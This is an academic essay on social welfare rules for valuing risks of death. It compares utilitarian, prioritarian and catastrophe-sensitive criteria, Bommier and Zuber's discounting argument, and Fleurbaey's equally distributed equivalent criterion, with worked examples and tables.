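In the table, u₁ and u₂ are Ann's and Bob's utilities, 1 for life and 0 for death, and E is the probability-weighted average over the two outcomes of the coin toss. A prioritarian rule gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Its function φ, here the square root, rises more slowly at higher levels of well-being. The further transformation h is the square root in the concave case and the square in the convex case.

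| Rule | Formula | Shared fate | Lottery | Named victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | E(u₁) + E(u₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | φ(E(u₁)) + φ(E(u₂)) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | E(φ(u₁) + φ(u₂)) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex post transformed, concave h | E(h(½φ(u₁) + ½φ(u₂))) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ex post transformed, convex h | the same | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe-sensitive, ε = ½ | E(u₁ + u₂ − εu₁u₂) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

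The ex ante prioritarian rule applies φ to each person's chances. An even chance of living counts for √½, or about 0.71, so two even chances are better than one certain life and one certain death. The ex post prioritarian rule applies φ to each person's final outcome. If people can only live or die, this changes only the values of life and death, so the ranking is the same as the utilitarian one.

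An ex post transformed rule combines the two people's outcomes on each side of the coin, applies h to the result and only then averages over the coin. With a concave h, losing the last survivor is worse than losing the first of two, so shared fate comes last. With a convex h it comes first. (One convex choice, which Fleurbaey defends, turns the score into the equally distributed equivalent.)

The catastrophe-sensitive rule comes from Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* For any number of people, its formula is the average of

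(1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)…].

With two people, this multiplies out to u₁ + u₂ − εu₁u₂. If ε is positive, two survivors are worth less than twice as much as one, which makes the planner catastrophe-averse. If ε is negative, the planner is catastrophe-accepting.

None of these rules ranks the lottery above every other option. The ex ante prioritarian rule ranks it equal to shared fate, and a catastrophe-averse rule ranks it equal to the named victim.

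### Why adding people up hides catastrophes

The utilitarian score and both prioritarian scores are sums with one term per person. Each term depends only on that person's own chances, which for Ann and Bob are the same in shared fate as in the lottery, so each score is the same in both cases. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, attribute the lack of catastrophe aversion to this structure, because the score does not depend on whether someone dies alongside many others or few. Rheinberger and Treich add that the standard economic models of climate change use utilitarian sums, so they are also neutral towards catastrophes.

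Such sums satisfy a condition called separability, which requires that the ranking of options not depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Any rule that is sensitive to catastrophes violates it. Suppose Ann lives on heads and dies on tails whatever the planner does, and the planner chooses which side of the coin saves Bob. Saving him on heads gives shared fate, and saving him on tails gives the lottery, so a catastrophe-averse planner picks tails. If Ann instead lives on tails and dies on heads, the same planner must save Bob on heads. The choice never affects Ann, and Bob's risk is always 1/2, yet what the planner does for Bob depends on her fate.

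A planner who prefers shared fate violates the condition in the same way. *Inequality aversion and separability* assumes that even a mild egalitarian will prefer shared fate to the lottery in a similar pair of situations, and uses this preference to explain why defining separability under risk is delicate.

Without separability, unrelated deaths can reverse a decision. Suppose one policy kills two people for certain, while another kills five with probability 0.18 and otherwise kills nobody. The ex post transformed rule u(d) = −d², which has a concave h, scores them −4 and −4.5, so the planner accepts the two certain deaths. If ten other people will die under either policy, the scores become −144 and −122.5, and the planner switches to the gamble, although nothing has changed for anyone whose fate depends on the choice.

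This can't happen under Bommier and Zuber's rule. Bystanders who are certain to live or certain to die multiply the product in the formula by the same factor in every state, so they don't change the ranking. Bystanders whose fates are uncertain but independent of the fates of the people affected don't change it either, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Bystanders matter only if their fates are linked to those of the people affected, as Ann's was to Bob's.

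A catastrophe-averse planner may also overrule everyone's preferences. With ε = ½, the lottery scores 1. Suppose a safer version of shared fate saves both people with probability 0.6. It scores 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so the planner still chooses the lottery. Yet under shared fate, Ann and Bob would each have a better chance of living, and fewer people would die on average. The choice violates the Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an option that is worse for everybody. Bommier and Zuber allow such violations deliberately. They require the planner to follow people's preferences only when risks are independent, so that the planner can judge shared dangers separately.

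Ex ante prioritarianism satisfies the Pareto principle but violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, as does Diamond's preference for fair lotteries. According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, researchers have hesitated between violating independence and violating the Pareto principle since Harsanyi's theorem.

### Equal risks or fewer catastrophes

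Adler and colleagues also examined cost-benefit analysis, which values a reduction in risk at what the people affected would pay for it. It tends to favour equal risks, though for a reason unrelated to fairness. People at higher risk will pay more for a given improvement in their odds, because money is less useful to someone who will probably die anyway. This preference for equal risks holds if the analyst asks what payment would be as good for people as the policy, but it can fail if the analyst asks what payment would cancel the policy's effect on them. Both cost-benefit analysis and the utilitarian rule in Adler and colleagues' model put a higher value on the safety of the rich, because survival is worth more to someone with more to spend.

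Neither cost-benefit analysis nor the ex ante prioritarian rule is catastrophe-averse. When everyone has the same wealth, the ex post transformed rules are catastrophe-averse if and only if h is concave. But no choice of h gives a preference for equal risks, because with equal wealth these rules depend only on the number of deaths, as Keeney's u does, and so give the lottery and the named victim the same score.

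Adler and colleagues conclude that none of the rules they studied has both properties, and present this as a stronger version of Keeney's result. In fact, no rule could pass both of their tests. Equalizing independent risks makes the death count more catastrophic, so one test requires the planner to favor the change and the other to reject it.

Under weaker tests, a planner would prefer equal risks when the death count stays the same, and a less catastrophic death count when individual risks stay the same. The earlier formula for W meets both conditions, and so does the sum of the ex ante prioritarian score and the transformed score with a concave h. With the figures in the table, this sum is 2.12 for the lottery, 1.91 for shared fate and 1.71 for the named victim. Adler and colleagues mention such hybrids but do not include them in their comparison.

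The same distinction explains an apparent disagreement about the ex ante prioritarian rule. Rheinberger and Treich call ex ante approaches neutral towards catastrophes, while Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, classify this rule as catastrophe-accepting when deaths are independent. The rule is neutral if individual risks stay fixed and only the links between deaths change. But it also favours equal individual risks, so a planner who follows it will accept a wider spread in the number of deaths to make risks more equal. For example, the planner prefers independent risks of 1/N for all N people to risks of 1/2 for two of them, although everyone could die in the first case and at most two in the second.

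The choice of rule affects spending as well as rankings. Rheinberger and Treich consider a society that can pay to limit the harm each victim suffers. A catastrophe-averse planner spends more than a utilitarian, because the protection helps most in the states with the most victims and the planner gives those states more weight. Whether this planner spends more as a risk becomes more catastrophic depends on finer details of how h curves.

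### Saving someone or saving everyone

If deaths are independent, some ex ante and ex post rules give the same ranking. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, classified the possibilities for two people, starting with independent risks. They found more ways to respect both ex ante and ex post aims when life and death are the only outcomes than in the general case.

Take a planner who cares only that somebody survives. With independent risks p₁ and p₂, the chance of this is 1 − p₁p₂. Making it as high as possible means making p₁p₂ as low as possible, which is the same as maximizing

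−log p₁ − log p₂.

This is a sum with one term per person, like an ex ante rule. But −log p rises ever faster as p falls towards zero, so the planner gains more by helping the person who is already safer.

A planner who cares only that everyone survives maximizes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), or equivalently

log(1 − p₁) + log(1 − p₂).

The ex ante prioritarian rule with the logarithm as φ favours the person at higher risk. If Ann's risk is 0.5, Bob's is 0.2, and the planner can lower one of these risks by 0.1, the rule favours lowering Ann's.

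| Policy | Chance that somebody survives | Chance that both survive |
|---|---|---|
| Help nobody | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Help Ann | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Help Bob | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Expected deaths fall from 0.7 to 0.6 whoever gets the help, so a utilitarian has no preference between helping Ann and helping Bob.

The priority for Ann is moderate, because the logarithm values equal percentage increases in survival chances equally. Raising her chance from 0.5 to 0.6 is a 20% increase, while raising Bob's from 0.8 to 0.97 is a 21% increase. Helping Bob would give a 0.485 chance that both survive, compared with 0.48 for helping Ann, so the planner would help Bob if only one of them could be helped. Someone who always helps the worst-off person would still help Ann.

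A planner who looks only at the number of survivors cannot give the exposed person a stronger priority than this. With two people, every ranking based only on the number of survivors fits the catastrophe-sensitive formula for some value of ε. When ε is 1, the ranking depends only on the chance that at least one person survives. As ε becomes more negative, the ranking gets closer to one based only on the chance that both survive.

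Even this priority for the more exposed person almost vanishes at the low risks common in public safety. If two people face risks of death of 0.003 and 0.001, a planner who wants both to survive values a small reduction in the higher risk only 0.2% more than the same reduction in the lower one, whereas a planner who wants at least one of them to survive values the reduction in the lower risk three times as much as the reduction in the higher one.

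Ex ante and ex post rules no longer match when deaths are linked, a case Bovens and Fleurbaey also consider. The chance that somebody survives is 100% in the lottery and 50% in shared fate, while the chance that both people survive is zero in the lottery and 50% in shared fate. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so no ex ante rule can reproduce the ranking given by either chance.

Links between risks also change who should get help. Suppose Ann's risk of death is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.2, but Bob now dies only when Ann does. The chance that at least one survives is 0.8, and the chance that both survive is 0.5. Lowering Bob's risk by 0.1 raises the chance that at least one survives to 0.9, but doesn't change the chance that both do, because Ann dies in those states anyway. Lowering Ann's risk by 0.1 has the same effects if it saves her in states where Bob dies too. If it saves her in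 states where she would have died alone, it raises the chance that both survive to 0.6 and leaves the chance that at least one survives at 0.8. The planner therefore needs to know in which states the protection works, as well as whom it protects.

### Choosing a concern to fit the case

Bovens later argued that the right ranking depends on the kind of risk the planner is judging. His examples have three people and three equally likely states. In a correlated risk (shared fate), all three people die in one of the states. In an anti-correlated risk (the lottery), a different person dies in each state. In a focused risk (the named victim), the same person dies in every state. Regulation would remove the danger but impose a cost, leaving everyone with a utility of 2/3. Average utility without regulation is also 2/3, so a utilitarian is indifferent to whether the government regulates.

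A planner might have any of four reasons to regulate. The reasons also determine which danger should come first if the budget is limited.

| What the planner wants to reduce | Unregulated risks, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | correlated, then the other two tied |
| Catastrophes | anti-correlated and focused tied, then correlated |
| Unequal chances | correlated and anti-correlated tied, then focused |
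| Risk to each individual | focused, then the other two tied |

The last row is surprising. A focused risk leaves no individual uncertain, because one person is doomed and the others are safe. Bovens admits that preferring it seems inhumane in food safety, but thinks it can be right elsewhere. If a college has places for two of three applicants, a reliable test concentrates the risk of rejection on the weakest applicant, which is better than a test that leaves much to chance.

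He also compares base jumping, which kills a few people from a small group who take very high risks, with city cycling, which kills just as many people from a much larger group. He would spend the money on the cyclists, because the jumpers chose their danger. But his reason is the jumpers' responsibility for the danger, which only happens to coincide with the pattern of risk in this case. If the people at high risk were miners with no other work available, the same pattern would be no reason to put them second.

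Bovens measures a concern by replacing the ordinary average with one that penalizes variation. In the basic version, which expresses a moderate concern, the planner averages the square roots of the values and squares the result. For catastrophes, the values are the average utilities in each state. A correlated risk with values of 0, 1 and 1 scores (2/3)² = 4/9, while an anti-correlated risk with 2/3 in every state scores 2/3. A parameter γ sets the strength of each concern, with 0 for no concern and 1/2 for the square-root version. The planner can combine several concerns.

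The choice of parameters needs care. If γ is the same for unequal chances and for individual risk, the two concerns cancel out, and the ex ante score no longer distinguishes a lottery from a named victim. If γ is 1 or more for catastrophes, any chance that everyone dies, however small, reduces the ex post score to zero. Bovens uses 3/2 in one illustration, so a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone dies gets the same ex post score as a certainty of it, and only the ex ante score separates the two.

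### Catastrophe aversion and later generations

Bommier and Zuber developed their rule to address the debate over discounting the future. Planners usually give less weight to the welfare of later generations, but critics object that when someone is born shouldn't affect how much their happiness counts. One reply is that later generations may never exist, so a planner who treats everyone alike can still discount at the rate at which the world might end. But common discount rates are between 1% and 5% a year. If the risk of extinction accounted for all of a 5% rate, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving the next 14 years.

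One answer is to treat the end of the world as a catastrophe, with non-existence in place of death. Each generation lives for one period, and the world has a chance r of ending in each period. The planner must follow people's own preferences about independent risks, ignore generations that are already dead, and not care which generation gets which standard of living. Only the utilitarian sum and the multiplicative formula satisfy both these conditions and expected utility.

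The discount rate follows from rewriting that formula. For a world that lasts a known number of periods, it equals

u₁ + (1 − εu₁) × (the same formula applied to all later generations).

The later generations exist only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − r. If every generation has utility u, each step into the future therefore multiplies the weight of a small benefit by (1 − r)(1 − εu). The discount rate is the amount lost at each step:

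r + (1 − r)εu.

With r = 0.001 and εu = 0.02, for example, the rate is about 2.1% per period, of which only 0.1 percentage points come directly from the risk of extinction. Even if r is tiny, the rate stays close to 2%. A benefit to the fiftieth generation matters only if the world lasts that long. By then many people will have lived, so a catastrophe-averse planner has less reason to value a further benefit. This planner most wants to avoid a short history in which the few people who lived made sacrifices for descendants who never existed.

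A negative ε, which goes with a preference for equal independent risks, instead lowers the discount rate below r. The two preferences in Keeney's conflict therefore imply different levels of saving for the future.

The argument shows that discounting needn't favour early generations, but it requires a strong aversion to catastrophe. Each period in the model is a whole lifetime, while the discount rates it is meant to explain are yearly. If a generation lasts 30 years, a rate of 2% a year amounts to about 45% per generation, so εu must be about 0.45 when extinction is very unlikely. The formula can never exceed 1/ε, which is then about 2.2 times the utility of a single generation, so a planner who discounts at 2% a year for this reason alone must regard an endless human future as worth little more than two generations.

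Bommier and Zuber report another uncomfortable consequence, that a catastrophe-averse planner would rather sacrifice the last generation for certain than give the last two generations an even chance of existing together. The planner has the same preference in the case of Ann and Bob, choosing one known victim over letting both live or die together.

In *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015) apply multiplicative preferences to an economy in which pollution may cause a catastrophic collapse. Without that danger, these preferences and ordinary discounting can both explain the same economy. Méjean et al. write in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* that the choice between them greatly affects how much mitigation is appropriate once pollution can cause a collapse. A planner therefore can't choose between them using data from an economy without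 that danger.

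## Why does Fleurbaey's criterion favour a shared fate?

The economist Marc Fleurbaey defends a criterion for judging risks that ranks a shared fate for Ann and Bob above a lottery to decide which of them dies. He published the argument in 2010 as an answer to Harsanyi's theorem, which seems to leave a planner no consistent way to value equality under risk. The preference for shared fates is a by-product of that answer.

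### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's planner ranks policies by the average of a score W for each outcome. The planner also follows the ex ante Pareto principle, which means preferring a policy that raises everyone's expected utility and being indifferent if no one's expected utility changes. W must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes this as the seminal work on combining preferences under risk.

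To see why, suppose one policy gives Ann and Bob a utility of 2 each, while another tosses a coin and gives the winner 4 and the loser 0. Each person's expected utility is 2 either way, so the planner must be indifferent:

½W(4, 0) + ½W(0, 4) = W(2, 2).

If the planner doesn't mind who wins, W(4, 0) and W(0, 4) are equal, so each equals W(2, 2). The planner must therefore consider it just as good for one person to have everything as for the two to share equally, even without a coin toss. An egalitarian has to give up either expected utility for the planner or the Pareto principle, and Fleurbaey objects to the usual way of giving up each.

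Ex ante egalitarians keep the Pareto principle and equalize people's expected utilities. Fleurbaey imagines that climate change will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse. Suppose everyone has a utility of 2 without climate change, and that with it half the world gets 4 and the other half 0. If the two scenarios are equally likely, everyone's expected utility is still 2, so an ex ante egalitarian considers the change harmless. But the same egalitarian would call either scenario a disaster if they knew it would happen. If the winners got 4.2, the egalitarian would even welcome the change, despite knowing that they would judge either outcome to be bad.

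Ex post egalitarians usually follow the ex post prioritarian rule, which applies a function φ, here the square root, to people's utilities before averaging them. The rule causes trouble even when no inequality can arise. Suppose everyone can either have a utility of 1 for certain or share a single coin toss that gives each of them 3.6 or 0. Everyone prefers the toss because its expected utility is 1.8. But the average of the square roots is about 0.95 for the toss and 1 for the certain outcome, so a planner who follows the rule rejects the toss. The utilities already include people's own caution about risk, so the planner has no reason to add more.

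### The criterion and its axioms

Fleurbaey's planner first finds the equally distributed equivalent in each state, which is the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. The planner then averages this level over the states. Fleurbaey calls the result the expected equally distributed equivalent. With n people, a common version of the level is

e = φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)) / n],

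where φ⁻¹ reverses φ. If φ is the square root, φ⁻¹ is squaring, and utilities of 4 and 0 have an equivalent of ((2 + 0)/2)² = 1. The planner would give up half of the total to make the two people equal.

Fleurbaey assumes a fixed population, known probabilities, and utilities that are comparable between people and contain everything relevant about an outcome. He then uses four axioms.

- Weak dominance: if one policy's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, the policy is at least as good.
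- Strict dominance: if its outcome is better in every state, the policy is better.
- Weak Pareto for equal risk: if everyone is certain to end up equal under both policies, the planner prefers the one with the higher expected utility for everybody.
- Weak Pareto for no risk: if there is no uncertainty, the planner prefers the policy that is better for everybody.

The proof requires only one of the two dominance axioms. It starts with a single, riskless outcome and compares it with one in which everyone has the same level of well-being. The planner judges the equal outcome worse than the actual one when that level is very low and better when it is very high. Pareto for no risk ensures that this judgment switches only once as the level rises. The level at which it switches is the equally distributed equivalent.

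We now replace the outcome in every state with its equivalent. This makes no state better or worse, so dominance implies that the policy is no better or worse either. (The planner's preferences may contain sudden jumps, so Fleurbaey's proof adds or subtracts a tiny amount at this point.) In each state, everyone now has the same well-being. Pareto for equal risk therefore applies, and the planner must choose the policy that gives each person the higher expected utility, which is the average of the equivalents.

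The criterion averages across possible outcomes because the planner follows people's own expected utilities when they all face the same risk. The proof does not assume that the planner follows expected utility theory. The axioms also do not require any dislike of inequality, since a utilitarian who uses average utility as the equivalent satisfies all four.

### Scoring the coin tosses

If φ is the square root function and utility is 1 for life and 0 for death, one death among two people has an equally distributed equivalent of (½)² = 0.25.

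| Danger to Ann and Bob | Possible equivalents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Named victim | always 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lottery | always 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independent risks of 1/2 | 1, 0.25 or 0, with chances 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.375 |
| Shared fate | 1 or 0, with equal chances | 0.5 |

A utilitarian scores all four at 0.5. Fleurbaey's planner marks down the first three because they can create inequality, but shared fate never leaves one person better off than the other. According to *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022), Broome had already argued in 1991 that shared fate is better than the lottery for this reason.

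In the replacement step of the proof, the planner considers the lottery as good as giving both people 0.25 for certain. Shared fate is an even chance that both get 1 or both get 0. Ann and Bob would both choose shared fate over the certain 0.25.

A planner who accepts the axioms but wants to rank the lottery first must give one life and one death an equivalent above 0.5, say 0.6. That planner would rather one person have 1 and the other 0 than both have 0.55. Under Fleurbaey's axioms, then, a catastrophe-averse planner must like unequal outcomes. This objection is stronger than Keeney's, which concerned unequal chances, and it holds however the deaths are linked. A catastrophe-averse planner who dislikes inequality has to reject one of the axioms, most plausibly Pareto for equal risk.

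With N people and a square-root φ, the score when d of them die is (1 − d/N)². The score depends only on the number of deaths and is convex in it, so Keeney's theorem allows it. With 100 people, options A and B score 0.9801, option C scores 0.980199 and option D scores 0.99. Any other strictly concave φ ranks the options in the same order.

### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the planner's values and knows which state will occur. If the adviser would recommend the same policy in every state, the planner can work out the advice without knowing the state, and should follow it.

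Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, turn this into an argument against the ex ante Pareto principle. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them, and she can produce only one of two medicines. The first would leave both children with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8 each). The second would give one child perfect sight (1) and leave the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so the Pareto principle favours it.

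Suppose each child has a guardian who considers only that child's interests. Knowing no more than Teresa, both guardians would choose the risky medicine. But if Teresa knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, she couldn't justify giving him the risky medicine by pointing out that his guardian, who didn't know this, had agreed. Fully informed guardians would disagree, and Teresa, who gives priority to the worse off, would side with the guardian of the unlucky child. She can work out in advance that she would choose the equal medicine whichever child turned out to be unlucky, so she should choose it now.

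The argument depends on how strongly Teresa dislikes inequality. With a square-root φ, the outcome with utilities of 1 and 0.65 has an equivalent of about 0.816, which is above 0.8, so she would choose the risky medicine even with full information.

For Ann and Bob, the argument explains why the planner gives the lottery no credit for its uncertainty. The planner already knows that one person will live and one will die, and the coin only decides which. But the argument can't show that shared fate is better than the lottery. A fully informed adviser would recommend shared fate if the coin were going to land on heads, since both would then live, and the lottery if it were going to land on tails, since shared fate would then kill both. The planner can't guess which recommendation the adviser would make, so the principle doesn't settle the choice, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge for cases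 in which everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. In such cases the planner follows people's own expected utilities, because the uncertainty hides no conflict between them. The case for shared fate therefore needs both the argument about full information and this use of expected utilities, and someone can accept the first without the second.

### Individual risk without social risk

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, describe the difference in terms of what is uncertain for society. A casino lottery with a fixed number of winners is risky for each player but not for the group, because the final distribution is known. When everyone shares one fate, society faces exactly the risk that each person faces. Under the full Pareto principle, the planner must ignore this difference, because the principle uses only each person's own prospects and leaves out how they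 are correlated.

Fleurbaey and Zuber also let people differ in their willingness to take risks. As before, the planner replaces the outcome in each state with an equal outcome that is just as good. The planner then finds the certain outcome that each person would consider as good as the resulting gamble, and compares the well-being that these certain outcomes would give. If the planner also follows expected utility theory, they rank options by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but calculate it after removing the inequality from each state.

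Even a slight extension of the Pareto principle severely restricts how a planner can rank risks. Suppose the planner must also respect unanimity when people compare an equal risk with a certain but unequal outcome. If the planner follows expected utility theory, favours equality and ignores attitudes to risk when nothing is uncertain, the planner must consider only the worst-off person in each state and judge the resulting risk as the most risk-averse member of society would.

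Fleurbaey and Zuber apply the weaker version to catastrophes such as extreme climate change or a meteor strike. The present generation can pay a tax that lowers the probability of a catastrophe for the next generation. A simple example has two generations of equal size, a small probability of catastrophe, a square-root φ and people who are neutral towards risks to their well-being.

| Well-being now | Next generation normally | Next generation after a catastrophe | Utilitarian | Fleurbaey and Zuber |
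|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3% | 1.7% |

The last two columns show the share of present well-being that each planner would give up to lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. In the first row, the catastrophe leaves the next generation far worse off than the present one, so avoiding it also avoids inequality. In the second row, it only brings an otherwise richer next generation down to the present level.

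A planner who prefers shared fates can therefore spend more than a utilitarian to prevent a catastrophe. But this isn't catastrophe aversion, because in the first row the same planner would sacrifice about 2% of present well-being to prevent an equal expected number of isolated deaths in the next generation.

### Overruling a unanimous choice

A planner who departs from the ex ante Pareto principle will sometimes choose a policy that everybody would reject. Fleurbaey replies that the planner need respect a unanimous preference only if people would still hold it with full information. Ann and Bob may both accept a coin toss that gives one of them 4 and the other 0, but one of them is certain to lose and would have opposed the toss had they known the result. A planner who gives both of them 2 instead follows the loser's informed preference.

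That reply works when the planner knows the final distribution, but the criterion can overrule people in other cases too. Suppose a weaker form of shared fate saves both Ann and Bob with probability 0.3 and otherwise kills both. It scores 0.3, so the planner prefers it to the lottery, which scores 0.25. Yet the lottery gives each person a 0.5 chance of survival, and the expected number of deaths is 1 instead of 1.4. A fully informed planner would prefer the lottery 70% of the time, so the appeal to information doesn't settle the matter. The planner can defend the choice only by first treating the lottery as 0.25 for each person and then observing that both would prefer a 0.3 chance of 1. Anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has a reason to doubt one of these two steps.

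People might also claim the right to choose their own risks. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that it is unclear whether following ill-informed wishes promotes autonomy, and that autonomy covers only choices people are entitled to make. Teresa controls the medicine, so the choice is hers even if Adam and Bill are adults. It is harder to argue that such a choice belongs to a public agency. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, judging that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits, although screening would have helped some of those who ended up worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that officials who act as the women's agents shouldn't recommend screening that is bad for each woman in expectation. But they argue that the officials might move money from other services to make screening less harmful,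 even if this slightly lowered every woman's expected health overall.

Some versions of the criterion overrule people less often. Fleurbaey describes a family that gives fixed weights to positions, for example 3/4 to the worse-off of two people and 1/4 to the better-off, whoever they are. A planner using these weights still scores one certain death among two people at 0.25. But if Bob is worse off than Ann in every state, the score is 3/4 of Bob's expected utility plus 1/4 of Ann's, so the planner accepts anything they both want. The planner can go against their shared wishes only when a gamble might change who is worse off.

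Others have questioned the principle itself. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that its definition is incomplete. One way of completing the definition turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism, while another, which the paper considers more promising, keeps the original rationale. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) poses a challenge from the utilitarian side by deriving the maximization of expected total well-being from dominance conditions for society and for individuals. Fleurbaey already accepts dominance for society, so he would have to reject it for individuals. His criterion does conflict with individual dominance, since the planner just described gives Ann and Bob a 0.3 chance of life when each could have had 0.5.

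Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025) observe in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk* that no ranking meets minimal requirements of fairness, rationality and respect for people's ex ante preferences all at once, so a choice is still needed. They explore three options. The planner can drop the ex ante Pareto principle and use the equally distributed equivalent, stop following expected utility theory, or compare people's well-being by their attitudes to risk even when there is no risk.

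### Counting people who are not at risk

Suppose Ann can keep a utility of 2 or toss a coin for 4 or 0, while Bob has 2 either way. Ann is indifferent between the two options, and Bob is unaffected. But with a square-root φ, the planner scores the safe option at 2 and Ann's gamble at about 1.71. The gamble scores lower because it is certain to make Ann and Bob unequal.

Fleurbaey admits that the argument from information is weak here, because the planner learns almost nothing from Bob's presence about how the gamble will end. The problem becomes stranger when the people who face no risk are dead. Including past generations may require the planner to find out how well they lived before deciding what risks the living may take, but leaving them out may change the ranking of policies merely because more people have died.

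Fleurbaey proves that the obvious repair, letting any group take an equal risk if everyone in the group wants it and nobody else is affected, eliminates the egalitarian part of the criterion. The following three policies illustrate this, where ε is a small amount.

| Policy | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles | 4 + ε, 2 | ε, 2 |
| Nobody gambles | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| They gamble together | 3 − ε, 3 − ε | 1 − ε, 1 − ε |

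Ann's gamble raises her expected utility and doesn't affect Bob, so under the repair it is better than not gambling. Not gambling is better for both people than gambling together, which gives each an expected utility of 2 − ε. Ann's gamble must therefore be better than gambling together. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, gambling together gives an equal outcome with almost the same total. An egalitarian prefers that outcome in both cases, so by dominance gambling together can't rank below Ann's gamble. With this repair, only a weighted sum of expected utilities fits the axioms.

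Fleurbaey says there is probably no easy answer, but he offers several considerations that make the problem less serious. Taking past generations into account is less odd than it sounds, because the planner objects only to gambles that might leave people worse off than their ancestors, an objection similar to principles of sustainability. Bob's presence also provides a little information, since it means the worst-off person can't end up above 2. Leaving out the dead would rarely cause inconsistency in practice, because few decisions affect only future generations. Finally, a planner who regrets the inequality a gamble creates may still allow it if stopping people would make everyone miserable.

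In *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013), Fleurbaey and Zuber asked which versions of the criterion let the planner ignore the utilities of the dead. Only utilitarianism and a special multiplicative form do. One example of the multiplicative form is the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of u₁ × u₂. As with Bommier and Zuber's rule, Bob's utility can't change the ranking if it is certain, so the planner still objects to Ann's gamble but no longer needs to know how well off Bob is. This works only within limits on people's utilities. If death has a utility of 0, a single death brings the geometric mean to 0, and the planner can't distinguish one death from a hundred.

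### A fair lottery and a named victim

The lottery and the named victim both score 0.25, so the criterion has the same weakness that Diamond and Broome found in counting deaths. Fleurbaey relies on Broome's reply that the utilities can already include any unfairness.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve show how this would work without including fairness in the utilities. They distinguish two reasons for drawing lots. The first is that a lottery prevents favouritism. If that is the only reason, an impartial planner has no reason to prefer a lottery, and the equal scores are correct. The second is that a chance is itself a good that people can share equally. If so, dying after a fair draw is less unfair than dying without one. A fully informed planner would then prefer the lottery in every state, so dominance also supports it.

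Bardier and colleagues have tried to write such a preference into the formula, in work they describe as unfinished. In one version, the planner multiplies the equally distributed equivalent by a factor that falls below 1 when people's expected outcomes are unequal. With square roots throughout, the factor for the named victim is about 0.97, which lowers the score to about 0.243, while the lottery stays at 0.25 and shared fate at 0.5. Another version gives more weight to the outcomes of people who had worse prospects, so that the planner may compensate them afterwards. The adjustment ranks the named victim below the lottery, but it doesn't help a planner who dislikes catastrophes, because everyone has the same chances in the lottery and in shared fate.

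Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey have also developed a broader theory that counts inequality in both outcomes and life chances. *Egalitarianism about expected utility* objects that their measure of life chances doesn't consistently respect the ideas behind it, and that it inherits the problems of average utilitarianism when policies change the size of the population.

### Accepting a small chance that everyone dies

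Among 100 people, the first death lowers the square-root score by 0.0199 and the last by 0.0001, so the planner considers the first death 199 times as bad as the last. To save one person from certain death, this planner would accept almost a 2% chance that all 100 die, or nearly two expected deaths instead of one. A planner who dislikes inequality more would accept an even higher chance. One who looks only at the worst-off person in each state gives one certain death a score of 0, and so prefers even a 98% chance that everyone dies to that.

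Fleurbaey calls the wish to avoid catastrophes an illusion. He thinks it appeals to people because they worry that a disaster for one generation may prevent later ones from existing. His model already counts everyone who matters, including future people, so that worry gives no further reason to avoid a shared risk. He also observes that a danger that kills everyone or no one minimizes the probability that anybody dies, and he agrees with Keeney that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on a few people.

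The reply explains away one source of the intuition, but there may be others unrelated to equality or later generations. It also makes the criterion less favourable to real disasters than the example of Ann and Bob suggests. In Fleurbaey's own illustration, a hazard threatens two people in a larger population, while everyone else is safe. The table gives the value of removing the hazard, with a square-root φ and one expected death in each case.

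| Hazard to two people | Population of 2 | Population of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them dies | 0.75 | 0.0199 |
| Independent risks of 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.01985 |
| Both die or neither does | 0.5 | 0.0198 |

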